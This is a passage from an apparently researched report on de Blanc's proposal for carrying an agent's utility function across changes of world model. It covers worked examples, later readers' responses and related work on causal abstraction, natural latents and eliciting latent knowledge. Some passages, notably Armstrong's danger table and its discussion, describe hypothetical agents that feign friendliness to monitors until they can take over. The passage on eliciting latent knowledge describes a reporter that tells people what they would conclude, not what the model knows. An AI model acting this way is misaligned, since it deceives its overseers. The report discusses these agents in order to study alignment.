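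The KL divergence is infinite here because the translated model gives zero probability to the place where the agent ends up. In the corridor of squares, φ and φ⁻¹ avoided this by spreading probability over several squares. Spreading it smoothly along a line doesn't work, because each point still has probability zero.

Noise makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends heavily on the amount of noise. If each move has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the divergence is about 2 nats. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, it is about 200 nats, although the mapping is the same and still wrong by 25 centimetres.

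The Kantorovich metric gives about 0.25 metres in all three cases, which seems much more sensible. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) uses this metric to build its bisimulation metrics, and notes that a program can approximate the Kantorovich metric by dividing the problem into finitely many pieces.

Changing the measure of error would still leave open how to weight the states. De Blanc adds up the errors over all states equally, but a continuous model has infinitely many states, and what counts as equal weight depends on the scale used to measure them. For the spacecraft, weighting velocities equally would weight rapidities unequally. Choosing a scale amounts to choosing labels for the states, and de Blanc's first requirement was that labels should not matter.

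### Large models

A model with twenty yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ states, or about a million. If both models are this size, φ and φ⁻¹ each have 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 × 10¹². At eight bytes per entry, each would take almost nine terabytes to store.

Scoring one pair of mappings requires four multiplications of matrices of this size for each action. Done directly, the four products take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ scalar multiplications, or about 77 minutes on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ a second. Hill-climbing has to score many pairs, and it may still stop at a poor one because the search problem isn't convex.

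The Kantorovich metric would require even more computation. The KL divergence between two columns is a sum of about a million terms. Ferns and colleagues give a worst-case running time for one Kantorovich comparison that grows as n³ log n, where n is the number of states. For a million states, that is on the order of 10¹⁹ steps.

The obvious way to make φ smaller is to use the structure of the models. If each old variable depended on only two of the new ones, φ would need just 20 tables of four probabilities each, or 80 numbers. But the program would have to find the right two new variables for each old one. Each old variable has 190 possible pairs, which makes more than 10⁴⁵ combinations.

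An agent may also use several levels of description at once. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an AI safety reference site started by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an agent that thinks about wings when it does aerodynamics and about atoms when it does chemistry. According to the page, nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with such layered models, even with unlimited computing power. The page also predicts that an agent will find more efficient ways to represent what it values long before it discovers new physics. If so, agents will need to translate their utility functions early and often, in models that are too large for de Blanc's search.

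### One model instead of two

An agent can be unsure which model is true and, within a given model, which state the world is in. De Blanc treats these as separate kinds of uncertainty but suggests that it might be better not to. The programmers could instead specify a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the others.

One way to build such a model is to put the states of the old and new models side by side, with no transitions between the two groups. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) combines models this way and defines the distance between them as the distance between their starting states. The heating controller's combined model has five states. The old Cold and Warm have utilities of 0 and 1, and the three new states have no assigned utility. Uncertainty about which model is true becomes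 uncertainty about which group contains the actual state.

The program then no longer needs a mapping in each direction. It only has to fill in the missing utilities, which it could copy from states that behave alike. Bisimulation would give the new Cold state a utility of 0 and both kinds of warm room a utility of 1. Because there would be no return map, the extra detail would carry no penalty.

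The programmers could also leave an old state blank if they had never decided how good it was, or add a utility for a new state they understood. In the corridor, someone who knew that the charging point was at new square 4 could give that square a utility of 1. De Blanc's U∘φ can't use this kind of information.

The hard part is still deciding how to generalise. The lever's new positions P and Q resemble Up and Down equally well in the combined model, as they did in separate models. Colthurst's choice between a staircase and a slope also remains, now as a choice between two ways of filling in missing values.

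### Does an agent ever change its ontology?

In 2011, a reader of an online post about failed translations objected that an agent of the usual theoretical kind would never face de Blanc's crisis. Such an agent starts with a prior over a set of hypotheses. Evidence shifts probability among these hypotheses but cannot add new ones. If the designers wrote the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, the utility function applies to everything the agent will ever consider. The reader thought the agent would either become increasingly confused or, if its ontology was rich enough, use it to explain its new observations.

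The corridor shows what confusion might look like. Suppose the agent can only imagine corridors with four squares, and thinks that a move fails with probability 0.01. It expects to cross in three moves, but the real corridor takes four, so it concludes that one move failed. After ten crossings it has counted ten failures in 40 moves, when it expected 0.4. Its utility function still applies to the four squares it believes in.

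In Arbital's example of a richer ontology, an agent considers only universes made of classical atoms and has the goal of making diamond, which it defines as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, its simplest explanation could be that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect much diamond in our universe.

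The objection is right about these agents, but the problem remains. An agent with undefined utilities cannot compare plans, so at least its designers are likely to notice. The diamond agent pursues a well-defined goal, but that goal is defined for a universe that does not exist. The reader who raised the objection also accepted that a goal written by human designers might stop corresponding to reality as the designers intended.

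De Blanc presents the switch between two models as a simplification. For a real agent, he planned to translate the goal into all its possible models in advance. The programmer could describe these models concisely as a parametric family, such as corridors of every length from 4 to 100 squares. The agent would then never change its ontology, only its confidence in each length. This would also let people inspect the translations while they can still correct them. The plan fails if the true model is outside the family. An agent that knows only about straight corridors would have the same problem as Arbital's diamond agent if it reached a fork.

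Hibbard's agent learns its model first and then looks in it for what it values, such as a particular person whose health it should protect. The designers do not have to anticipate the model, but the agent may find no match. De Blanc's search, by contrast, returns utilities as long as some mapping has a finite score, even if nothing in the new model matches what the agent valued in the old one.

Translating into a whole family of models also makes ties more dangerous. Suppose a family contains 1,000 models of the lever that differ slightly in how often it sticks. For each one, the search matches P with Up or Down at random, so P has a utility of 1 in about half the models and 0 in the rest. If the agent considers all the models equally likely, P and Q each have an average utility of about 0.5, and the agent is nearly indifferent to where the lever is. The program could avoid this by starting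 each search from the mapping it found for the most similar model.

### Translating in two steps

An agent that learns for long enough may change its model several times. It could translate its goal from each model to the next, or always translate from the original model directly to the newest one. The two methods can give different results.

Suppose an agent has a sensor that reads the same everywhere and a dial with six settings, each of which moves the agent directly to one position. The agent's first model has two positions, A with utility 0 and B with utility 1. Its second model has three positions, and its third has six, one for each setting.

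| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the first model | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Position in the second model | K | K | L | L | M | M |
| Utility in the third model, translated directly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility in the third model, translated through the second | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from position L. Setting 3 used to lead to A and setting 4 to B, but in the second model both lead to L. The best φ therefore divides L equally between A and B, which gives L a utility of 0.5. When the third model separates the two settings again, both get that same utility.

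If settings 5 and 6 stop working, an agent that translated its utility function directly from the first model to the third will choose setting 4. An agent that went through the second model will be indifferent between settings 3 and 4, although the two settings differ in both its first and third models.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure would not help, because any method has to give L a single utility, which erases the distinction between settings 3 and 4.

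The agent can avoid the problem by keeping its first model and utility function and translating from them every time. De Blanc's plan for a family of models does this, since the programmer specifies the goal in one model and the program translates it from there into all the others. But the first model may have very little in common with the latest one, even though each step between them was small enough to translate reliably.

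### How people reinterpret their values

De Blanc points out that people also have ontological crises, and proposes finding out what cognitive algorithms they use to resolve these crises. This could help build agents that maximise human values, since those values have to carry over when people's understanding of the world changes.

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that people mostly avoid the problem. He illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that collects spare change around the house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the kind of input it requires, so the robot's program crashes.

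Wei Dai thinks people can still function after learning physics because they keep their everyday model, in which the self, other people and lifeless matter are basic things, and pain is something like a label attached to a person. They leave their values unchanged and add a few rules for using physics in particular situations. For example, an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain. Wei Dai calls this "rather clever", but doubts that it will still work if people can copy themselves many times or merge into group minds.

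If he is right, people are more like the agent that never leaves its ontology than the one in de Blanc's paper. In that case, humans may have no algorithm for translating values that a programmer could copy.

One reply to Wei Dai argued that the translation already exists. The world produces a person's mental picture, and the person judges that picture, so the two processes together give a judgement of the world. This has the same form as U∘φ, with perception as φ. But if a convincing forgery produces the same picture as a happy friend does, the combined process assigns both the same value. De Blanc saw this weakness in goals about percepts.

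Writers also disagree about what counts as a human example. LessWrong's reference page uses the loss of religious faith. Wei Dai replies that this is a mild case at most, because a world without gods is the old kind of world with the number of gods set to zero. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), takes the example more seriously. He imagines a Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, now justifying it by the common good. He adds that most human actions have several motives. Someone who avoids stealing out of honesty, fear of punishment and the memory of being robbed would probably still avoid it after losing one of these reasons. De Blanc's agent has a single utility function defined on a single model, so it has no other motives to fall back on.

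Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* addresses what people should do, a different question from de Blanc's. Its answer is that if something you value turns out to consist of smaller parts, you should by default value those parts, in that arrangement, as you valued the whole. For example, someone who valued warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. According to the page, this is harder if an old concept covered two different things, such as the heat of a fire and the "heat" of a chilli pepper.

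Sometimes the new description also reveals borderline cases. Arbital gives the example of chimpanzees, which have some of people's mental abilities but lack others, such as recursive language. Once "person" is defined in terms of such abilities, the definition implies an answer to how much chimpanzees matter. De Blanc's method might match a chimpanzee partly with "person" because of how it behaves, and give it part of a person's value. Most people would want to consider more than its behavior before settling on that value.

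Wei Dai raises the possibility that no translation of human values is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, because evolution put human world models together piecemeal. De Blanc's search could not reveal this, since it would still return the mapping with the lowest score.

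## How was the proposal received, and what was taken from it?

De Blanc ended his paper by saying he hoped other thinkers would consider his questions, and several did. Up to 2016, the writers who cited him mostly used his account of the problem or the phrase "ontological crisis". No one else is known to have implemented or extended his score. Colthurst engaged with the method most closely, but he proposed a different way to fill in the new utilities and thought the agent shouldn't need to search for φ.

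The examples and calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

### The first readers

The user jimrandomh posted the paper's abstract on the forum LessWrong on 21 May 2011, where it drew two comments, according to the site. Wei Dai's 2012 post about ontological crises in people, which borrowed de Blanc's phrase, drew 69 comments.

The first commenter on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* agreed that the problem was important, but said that choosing an ontology and moving from one to another seemed to involve so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". The commenter wondered whether de Blanc took the approach seriously or was only using it to teach. The other commenter liked the idea of minimising the differences between the models, but found much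 of the paper unexplained, including the choice of KL divergence.

De Blanc had partly answered the first commenter in the paper, where he writes that he wants to open the book on ontological crises, not close it. The commenter was right that an algorithm cannot settle everything. We can't tell from De Blanc's score where the corridor's extra square is, or whether a utility function describes a slope or a staircase. But these gaps are much easier to find once someone has written down an algorithm. A purely verbal discussion of the corridor would probably have concluded that the agent ends up at the right end, without finding them.

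### When a translation goes wrong

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong, who later wrote about agents that change their values, called de Blanc's approach sensible. He then asked how bad the results could be if an approach of this kind failed. He used de Blanc's problem but neither applied nor changed the method.

Armstrong imagined an agent that believes in Newtonian physics and wants to maximise pleasure over time. In Newtonian physics everyone shares the same time, but in relativity a moving person's clock runs slow. He suggested that after switching to relativity, the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

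Reasonable-looking translations could lead an agent to want everyone to travel at close to the speed of light, or to want everyone to stay at home. Suppose someone has 80 happy years left by their own clock. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, those years last about 567 years by clocks on Earth, so an agent that counts pleasure in Earth time would want everyone to travel. But if the agent counts the time each person experiences before a deadline 80 Earth years away, it would want everyone to stay at home, because a traveller would experience only about 11 years by then.

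Armstrong graded five possible outcomes, in a table that Pärnpuu reprints:

| Result of the crisis | Danger |
|---|---|
| The agent can no longer understand the world | None |
| A completely scrambled utility function, which the agent cannot influence | Low |
| A scrambled utility function, which the agent can influence | Very high |
| The old utility function with a lot of noise | Maximal |
| The old utility function with some noise | High |

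He thought the first outcome very unlikely, because the agent's own observations and deductions would probably have caused the crisis. An agent that has just worked out a better theory should be able to understand the world the theory describes.

The second could happen if utility came to depend on details that the agent can't control. For example, the molecules in a room can be arranged in a vast number of ways that look the same to a person. If high and low utilities were spread evenly over these arrangements, neither opening a window nor anything else the agent did would change the expected utility. Armstrong expected such an agent to do nothing.

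In the third case the agent has an alien goal that it can pursue. It would still have reasons to gather power and to seem friendly until it could take over. Armstrong thought people might at least notice such a bizarre goal. He considered a noisy version of the old goal even more dangerous, because the change would be harder to detect and, since human values are complex, could still lead to disaster. With only a little noise, some of the safety precautions built into the utility function might survive.

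De Blanc's method can produce several of these failures. The controller that came to care about the north wing, which it couldn't reach, belongs in the second row of the table. The blurred charging point and pit are a case of noise. The reversed lamp doesn't fit the table well, because its new utility function is an exact, noiseless reversal of the old one.

Some readers disputed the grades that Armstrong's typology treated as safer. One thought a scrambled goal was probably as dangerous as a slightly altered one, because even an agent about as clever as a person would see the advantage of pleasing the people monitoring it. The same reader doubted that an agent with hard-to-influence utilities would do nothing, since it might gather resources to find out whether it could influence them after all. Armstrong replied that he meant utilities that were impossible to influence. But an agent would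 have to be certain of this before it gave up, and another reader pointed out that it might suspect a fault in its own hardware.

A further objection was that parts of a program can keep working after its main goal stops making sense. A component that manages memory, for instance, might end up directing the agent's behaviour. This also matters for de Blanc's starting point, because an agent with undefined utilities can't compare plans as its designers intended, but will shut down quietly only if they have arranged for that.

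The reference entry on LessWrong explains ontological crises using de Blanc's argument that people build artificial agents to be useful, and includes a warning, similar to Armstrong's, that a change in an agent's preferences could go unnoticed. The Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research, carries the same entry and lists de Blanc's paper as further reading. The entry has helped make the problem and de Blanc's name for it better known, but it doesn't explain his mappings.

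### Finding diamond inside a program

By 2014, de Blanc's former institute had taken the name MIRI and posed a harder version of the problem. Soares and Fallenstein set out the institute's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). Like de Blanc, they want to judge an agent by what happens in the world, and they reject goals about observations.

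Soares and Fallenstein give the example of rating a system by how much diamond there is after it has acted. This goal, like that of Arbital's diamond agent, seems easy to define in terms of atoms. But their world models can be any Turing machine, in practice any computer program, together with a record of its exchanges with the agent. Such a program might predict the agent's observations perfectly without containing anything labelled "atom". They call the task of finding the goal's concepts inside a world model *ontology identification*, and they also ask which types of world model make it possible.

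They cite de Blanc in one sentence of this discussion, as a further reason to think an agent needs explicit mechanisms for handling changes of ontology. They use his problem as motivation there, but do not use his method.

Arbital separates two difficulties in the diamond example. The first is that people may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, which is the kind of difficulty de Blanc's quantum example raises. The second is that people may know exactly what diamond is made of and still be unable to find it in the agent's model. This difficulty would remain even if there were no more discoveries in physics.

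The problem disappears if the programmers choose the model's format. In Arbital's example, the model lists each atom's type number (6 for carbon) and the atoms it is bonded to. A short program can then count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The theoretical agent AIXI has no such format, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. People know the meaning only of these programs' inputs and outputs, such as a prediction of the next signal from a webcam.

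Arbital gives an extreme case in which one of these programs simulates a universe, finds an advanced civilisation in it and uses that civilisation to predict the webcam's signals. To measure the amount of diamond in the real world, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilisation had worked out the answer.

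De Blanc's method can handle an unfamiliar format if someone lists all the program's states. Suppose the lever's old model has the states Up and Down, a sensor that identifies them with certainty, and the actions "stay" and "switch". A new program counts switches instead of storing the lever's position. The count goes back to 0 after 3, and the program predicts the "Up" reading whenever the count is even. There is still a single best φ, which sends counts 0 and 2 to Up and counts 1 and 3 to Down. Its score is 8 ln 2, or about 5.55, because the old model has only one state for both even counts and one for both odd counts.

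De Blanc's method needs a complete list of each model's states and the transitions between them. A program with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, and a Turing machine has unlimited memory, so its list of states may be infinite. De Blanc starts with two fully specified models and asks how to match them, whereas in ontology identification, working out what the model represents is a large part of the task.

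Another difference is that φ matches whole states of the world, while a diamond is an object within a state. De Blanc mentions goals about objects at the start of his paper, but his method cannot match one object with another.

Arbital doesn't mention de Blanc. It calls the task of redefining a utility function after a change of model "utility rebinding", and states that there are no candidate formulas for it. This is too strong, since U∘φ is a candidate, although it works only for finite state models and often fails even for those. The statement is more accurate for the much richer models Arbital discusses.

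One of Arbital's suggestions would bring the problem closer to de Blanc's version by restricting the agent to models that people know how to read, such as networks of causes and effects. A program could then search the model for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for a structure that fits the description of carbon, with six things of one kind close to six of another and six of a third. De Blanc also matched by structure, but he matched two complete models, while this program would match a description of one kind of object.

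### Is the diamond problem a distraction?

A commenter on the Arbital page argued that the difficulty comes from the example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a world model by hand and point to the diamond in it. The commenter thought this approach would not work, even for diamonds, and argued that an agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning process to work that out again under a new theory of physics.

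This is also an objection to de Blanc, whose programmers write both the first model and its utility function by hand. It has some merit, because an agent that can learn a concept from examples might well be able to keep learning it. But an agent whose goal is about the world still has to connect its percepts with things outside itself. A contributor to another online discussion pointed out that a utility function on percepts can measure diamond only if it builds a world model from the percepts and finds the diamond in that model. The utility function itself then has to do the ontology identification.

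MIRI was also interested in agents that learn their goals. In *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces as the last of six reports on its research agenda, Soares discusses how a system could learn what to value from labelled examples. De Blanc instead takes the utility function as given and asks only how to carry it over to a new world model.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) shares one of de Blanc's concerns. He notes that reality looked Newtonian to scientists in past centuries, so a theory of learning shouldn't assume that today's physics is correct. He develops the point in his own way, by asking how an agent can learn about a universe that contains the agent and runs its computations.

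De Blanc's method relies on the agent affecting the world only through a fixed set of actions. Soares describes a game in which this assumption fails. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can easily take one, or it can solve a very demanding computational problem to open the box and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The result therefore depends on how hard the agent has been thinking as well as on what it finally does, whereas in de Blanc's models the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A programmer could add "think for another second" as an action, but would have to foresee that thinking mattered.

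### Should an agent judge its own change of model?

In 2015 Sarah Constantin called the paper a preliminary attempt. She took its main claim to be that small changes in an ontology should give near-isomorphisms between utility functions. This differs slightly from de Blanc's requirement, which applies to φ, the function that matches states, and sets no separate condition on the utilities. But if φ is nearly an isomorphism, the utilities will normally be similar too, so her reading is a fair summary of what he hoped for.

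She wanted more research on when a model's answers stay the same as people add or remove variables. She expected this to be useful in practice, because choosing models and their features still took a lot of human labour and judgement.

In her own proposal, the agent treats a change of ontology like any other action. It uses its current model to predict what would happen if it made the change, and its current values to judge the result. A person would likewise refuse a pill that turned them into a sociopath, even though they would be content after taking it. De Blanc's agent can't refuse the change, because it already believes the new model and only has to decide what to value.

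Constantin's test could protect an agent's goal from a harmful revision, but it depends on the model the agent is thinking of replacing. In the corridor, the agent would have to judge the five-square model using one with no fifth square. It might see no benefit in the change, or expect the wrong benefit.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) suggests almost the opposite, that people survive changes in their view of the world because their sense of self and their utility functions are imperfect. The essay uses "ontological crisis" for the general problem of carrying values from one model of reality to another. That suggestion is a reasonable account of how people keep going, but a person can recover from a crisis with quite different values. De Blanc wanted the agent to keep its original goal, and flexibility alone would not ensure that.

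### One problem or several?

The philosopher Pärnpuu gave the most detailed response to the problem before 2017. He credits de Blanc as the first to define it, but argues that it is several problems that need different solutions. His main distinction is between changes in a model's level of detail and changes in context.

| Kind of change | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat as the motion of molecules | A law that connects the old and new terms |
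| Several physical forms of one thing | Pain in people and in chimpanzees | More observation, or an understanding of the theories |
| Incompatible concepts | Mass in Newton's and Einstein's theories | An understanding of the theories |
| Wider or narrower surroundings | Punctuation, for a program that knew only letters | A test of whether the change serves the original goal |
| Social meaning | Who counts as a person | Evidence from language and behaviour |

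Pärnpuu considers the second kind harder than the first, because a simple law no longer connects the terms. De Blanc's φ can accommodate several forms of one thing, since it can map any number of new states to the same old one, as it did with the two kinds of warm room. But φ is scored only on how states behave and what the sensors show, and Pärnpuu warns that behaviour can be a misleading guide to mental states such as pain.

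When the agent's surroundings change, Pärnpuu suggests running simulations with the old and new models and keeping whichever makes the original goal easier to achieve. This makes sense for his language program because he would measure its success by how closely its texts resemble human ones, and that measure stays the same when the program learns about punctuation. It would be a bad rule for an agent that judged success by its own model, because the heating controller could then do best by adopting a model in which the room is always warm. Pärnpuu partly recognises this limitation, since he requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on the change.

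He also changes the corridor example. The agent can still move only left and right, but it learns that its corridor is one row of a four-by-four grid. Its goal still makes sense because every row has a right end. He then makes the first row five squares long and puts the agent in the second row, so it can't reach the square furthest to the right. He says it isn't obvious what would happen.

Pärnpuu does no calculations, but de Blanc's method suggests an answer. If the sensor detects the end of each row, the natural φ matches every row with the old corridor, and the agent should go to the right end of its own row. But the old model can't predict which row the agent is in. Even in the regular grid, this adds ln 4 to the mapping's score for each of the two actions in each of the 16 squares, about 44.4 in total. With a penalty that large, some less sensible mapping might have a lower score, as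 happened with the two wings of the building.

Pärnpuu treats goals that rest on a mistake as a special case. He imagines people in the Middle Ages building a machine to eradicate disease and telling it that witches cause disease. The machine kills witches until it learns that this has no effect on disease. He finds it hard to see what could justify translating "witches" into "bacteria and viruses".

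De Blanc's method has to match every reachable state in the old model with something in the new one, even if the old state contains things with no counterpart there, such as witches. So if the machine's utility function gave a low value to states with witches in them, and one of those states was reachable in the old model, the method would have to count something in the new model as a witch.

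## How do later ways of carrying values between models differ from it?

Most work since 2016 relies on something de Blanc's agent did not use, such as a proof that a translation exists or ratings from people. The method most similar to his score comes from outside AI safety. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, search for a mapping between two causal models of the same system. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a hidden variable in one model must also be present in another. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, define translations between a person's concepts and those of an AI system. None of these three papers cites de Blanc, so their similarities to his method are not evidence that they built on it.

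Two other proposals came from people working on AI safety. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In *Generalised models* (2020–21), a short series of posts, Armstrong returned to the problem he had discussed in 2011.

| Work | What it matches | What it needs in advance | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Blanc | Whole states | Both models and the old utilities | One small test |
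| Zennaro and colleagues | Values of variables | Both models, and which variables correspond | Four small tests and one on battery data |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Hidden variables | Two observations that both models predict alike | Proofs |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | A model's knowledge and answers to people's questions | Answers that people can check | Arguments and counterexamples |
| Lang and Forré | Features of an agent's behaviour | What people believe when they rate it | Proofs |
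| Armstrong | Possible worlds and their features | A relation between the worlds | Definitions and examples |

The corridor, heating and lever calculations in this section are this report's own.

### Learning a causal abstraction

A structural causal model lists variables and gives a rule for how each depends on its causes. It also predicts the effects of interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside. In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, one laboratory's model has smoking cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer, while another laboratory's model contains only smoking and cancer.

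An abstraction maps values in the detailed model to values in the simpler one. There are then two ways to predict the effect of an intervention. A researcher can use the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and use the simpler model. The abstraction is consistent if both routes give the same probabilities. For a cause X and an effect Y, the error is

D(α_Y μ, ν α_X)

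where μ and ν are the two models' tables of probabilities after an intervention, with μ for the detailed model. The maps α_X and α_Y translate the values of X and Y. The program looks for maps that make the largest such error as small as possible.

In de Blanc's setting, the detailed model is usually the new one, and φ translates both the present state and the next. The causal error then compares φT₁ˣ with T₀ˣφ, while de Blanc compares T₁ˣ with φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ. Both methods multiply probability tables along two routes and measure how much the results differ. The causal version compares them in the old model's states, so it doesn't need the return map φ⁻¹, which is the source of de Blanc's penalty for extra detail.

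The obvious φ for the two kinds of warm room has a causal error of zero. For the building's rooms, the causal error is zero when φ matches them by warmth and positive when φ matches them by wing. The controller would therefore keep its goal of a warm room.

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) also uses it and credits the measure to Rischel (2020). To calculate it, we average the two distributions, take the KL divergence of each from that average, and take the square root of the mean of the two divergences. It is symmetric and always finite. The thermometer's one-in-a-million "error" reading, which gave every candidate an infinite score under de Blanc's criterion, would produce a distance of only about 0.0006.

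As with the lever, though, dropping the return map lets a φ that ignores the original state fit well. Zennaro and colleagues guard against this by requiring each detailed value to map to a single simple value, and each simple value to have at least one detailed value mapped to it. Their program starts with probabilistic mappings, makes them more deterministic as it learns, and adds a penalty for any simple value that nothing maps to. When they removed the penalty in one test, the average error fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68, but the maps were further from the correct ones (5.0 instead of 3.0 on their measure).

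The penalty also has a drawback, because it forces the program to find a counterpart for every old value, including "witch", as de Blanc's infinite penalty does.

### The corridor without a return map

There are 240 ways to map the five new squares to the four old ones so that each old square has a counterpart. We can count how many predictions each mapping gets wrong, out of ten moves and five sensor readings. Four mappings get two wrong, the fewest possible, and each of them merges a pair of neighbouring squares.

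| New squares merged | Utilities if the goal was old square 4 | Utilities if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The tie remains despite the change in method, because the models still contain no information about where the extra square is. Counting mistakes follows de Blanc, who adds up errors. A rule based only on the worst error for any single square would do worse, since no mapping gets every move right and all 240 mappings would tie.

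Zennaro and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by assuming that researchers already know which variables correspond. Two laboratories can usually agree that both their models include a variable for smoking, even if they record it on different scales. De Blanc's score cannot use such knowledge, though it would often be available.

Their tests are also more extensive than his. They tested their method on four artificial problems with between 4 and 432 possible solutions, few enough to check them all and find the best. When the program learned all the maps together, its average distance from the best solution was 0.85, compared with 3.25 when it learned them separately. But the method is sensitive to its starting point, so they recommend running it from several, as de Blanc did.

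The researchers then linked two groups' models of how battery makers coat electrodes. They wanted to predict the amount of coating at a machine setting missing from one group's training data. With that group's data alone, the mean squared error was 1.86. Adding translated data from the other group, which had tried that setting, reduced it to 0.22. The uncertainties are large (1.75 and 0.26), but the translation helped with a task outside the mapping itself, which is a kind of evidence de Blanc never had.

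### Variables that must translate

A search for a mapping between two models always returns the best one it finds, even if that mapping is bad. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask when one agent can be certain, without seeing another agent's model, that its own concept exists in that model.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone determines the variable. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

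Their main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The proof is short:

- If Alice's variable is redundant, X₁ and X₂ both carry all the information about it. Bob's variable accounts for everything the observations share, so it must carry that information too.
- Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ alone must determine her variable. The same argument applies to X₂.

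Suppose two thermometers hang at opposite ends of a room that is equally likely to be warm or cold. If their errors are independent, their readings are correlated only because both depend on whether the room is warm. If each thermometer also reliably shows whether the room is warm, warmth is a natural latent. Any new model that predicts both readings as well as the old model did, and explains why they agree, must then contain warmth in some form.

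The theorem also covers approximate cases. If mediation is exact and each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits. A single reading from a thermometer that is right 60 per cent of the time leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the room is warm. The limit is then 1.94 bits, which guarantees nothing, because the uncertainty can't exceed one bit anyway. With 100 independent readings from each thermometer while the room stays the same, ε falls to about 0.083 and the limit to 0.17. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way.

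Someone still has to choose observations that suit the goal, and that choice matters as much as the observations' quality. One example from the work on natural latents is a Markov chain in which one part of the state lasts and the starting value of the rest soon has little effect. If we compare such a system at two distant times, only the lasting part is a natural latent. In the building with two wings, whether a room starts out warm changes its chance of being warm ten steps later by only 0.6 percentage points, while the wing never changes. If the observations show both warmth and wing but come from times that far apart, the theorem guarantees a translation for the wing but not for warmth. If they are two thermometer readings taken at the same time, and neither reveals the wing, it guarantees a translation for warmth but not for the wing.

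When the lever's sensor is uninformative, neither observation reveals the lever's position, so there is no guarantee. This seems a better answer than de Blanc's method gives, because its search picks one of two tied mappings at random.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the concept but doesn't show where, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The two agents must also agree in their predictions, whereas de Blanc's agent changes models because the new one predicts better. They need to agree only about the chosen pair of observations, so the theorem can still apply to whatever the old model got right, but it doesn't cover a goal that depended on the old model's mistakes.

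### A translator that fits the data and is still wrong

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* starts with a model that has learned to predict the world well, but people cannot read its inner workings. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a second system, a *reporter*, to answer questions about what the model has learned. People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check.

In training, a reporter that translates the model's knowledge into human terms could give the same answers as one that works out what a person would conclude from the evidence and says that. Their answers differ only when the evidence would mislead the person, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answer.

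The match held under the thermometer shows how this bears on de Blanc's method. Suppose the controller has three actions, "idle", "heat" and "match". Its old model has only the states Cold and Warm, and the thermometer always reads "low" in Cold and "high" in Warm. Since lighting a match produces a "high" reading, the old model predicts that "match" leads to Warm. The new model has a third state, in which the room is cold but the thermometer is hot:

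| Action | Result in the old model | Result in the new model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Cold | Cold room | Low |
| Heat | Warm | Warm room | High |
| Match | Warm | Cold room, hot thermometer | High |

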